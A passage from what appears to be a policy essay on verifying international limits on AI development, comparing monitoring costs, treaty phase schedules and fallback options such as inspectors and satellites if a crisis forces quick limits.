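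Spending on that equipment may gain more time than a faster schedule would. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation in Gan's example from 18.9 months to 31.8. At the original cost, cooperation would last 25.5 months if both governments also carried out the same verified safety research. If the cost of monitoring doubled, cooperation would not begin at all.

### Which remedy to choose

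At a sixfold yearly gain, the best compromise is probably to run phases 1 and 2 together, open the models in months 7 to 12 and let the limit tighten automatically from the date of signing. The limit would take effect in month 13. The governments would have the same three kinds of evidence as under the longer schedule, and engineers would have a year to prepare.

If the yearly gain is closer to 60-fold, or if a frightening incident makes waiting impossible, the governments should go straight to whatever limits they can verify. *The Scramble* argues that in such a crisis they would have to rely on spies, satellites, inspectors and export records, because there would be no time to invent anything better. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends preparing by building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once leaders want to. Even half a trial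 would provide part of that system, because inspectors would already have visas, a list of large sites and some experience of what access the other government allows.
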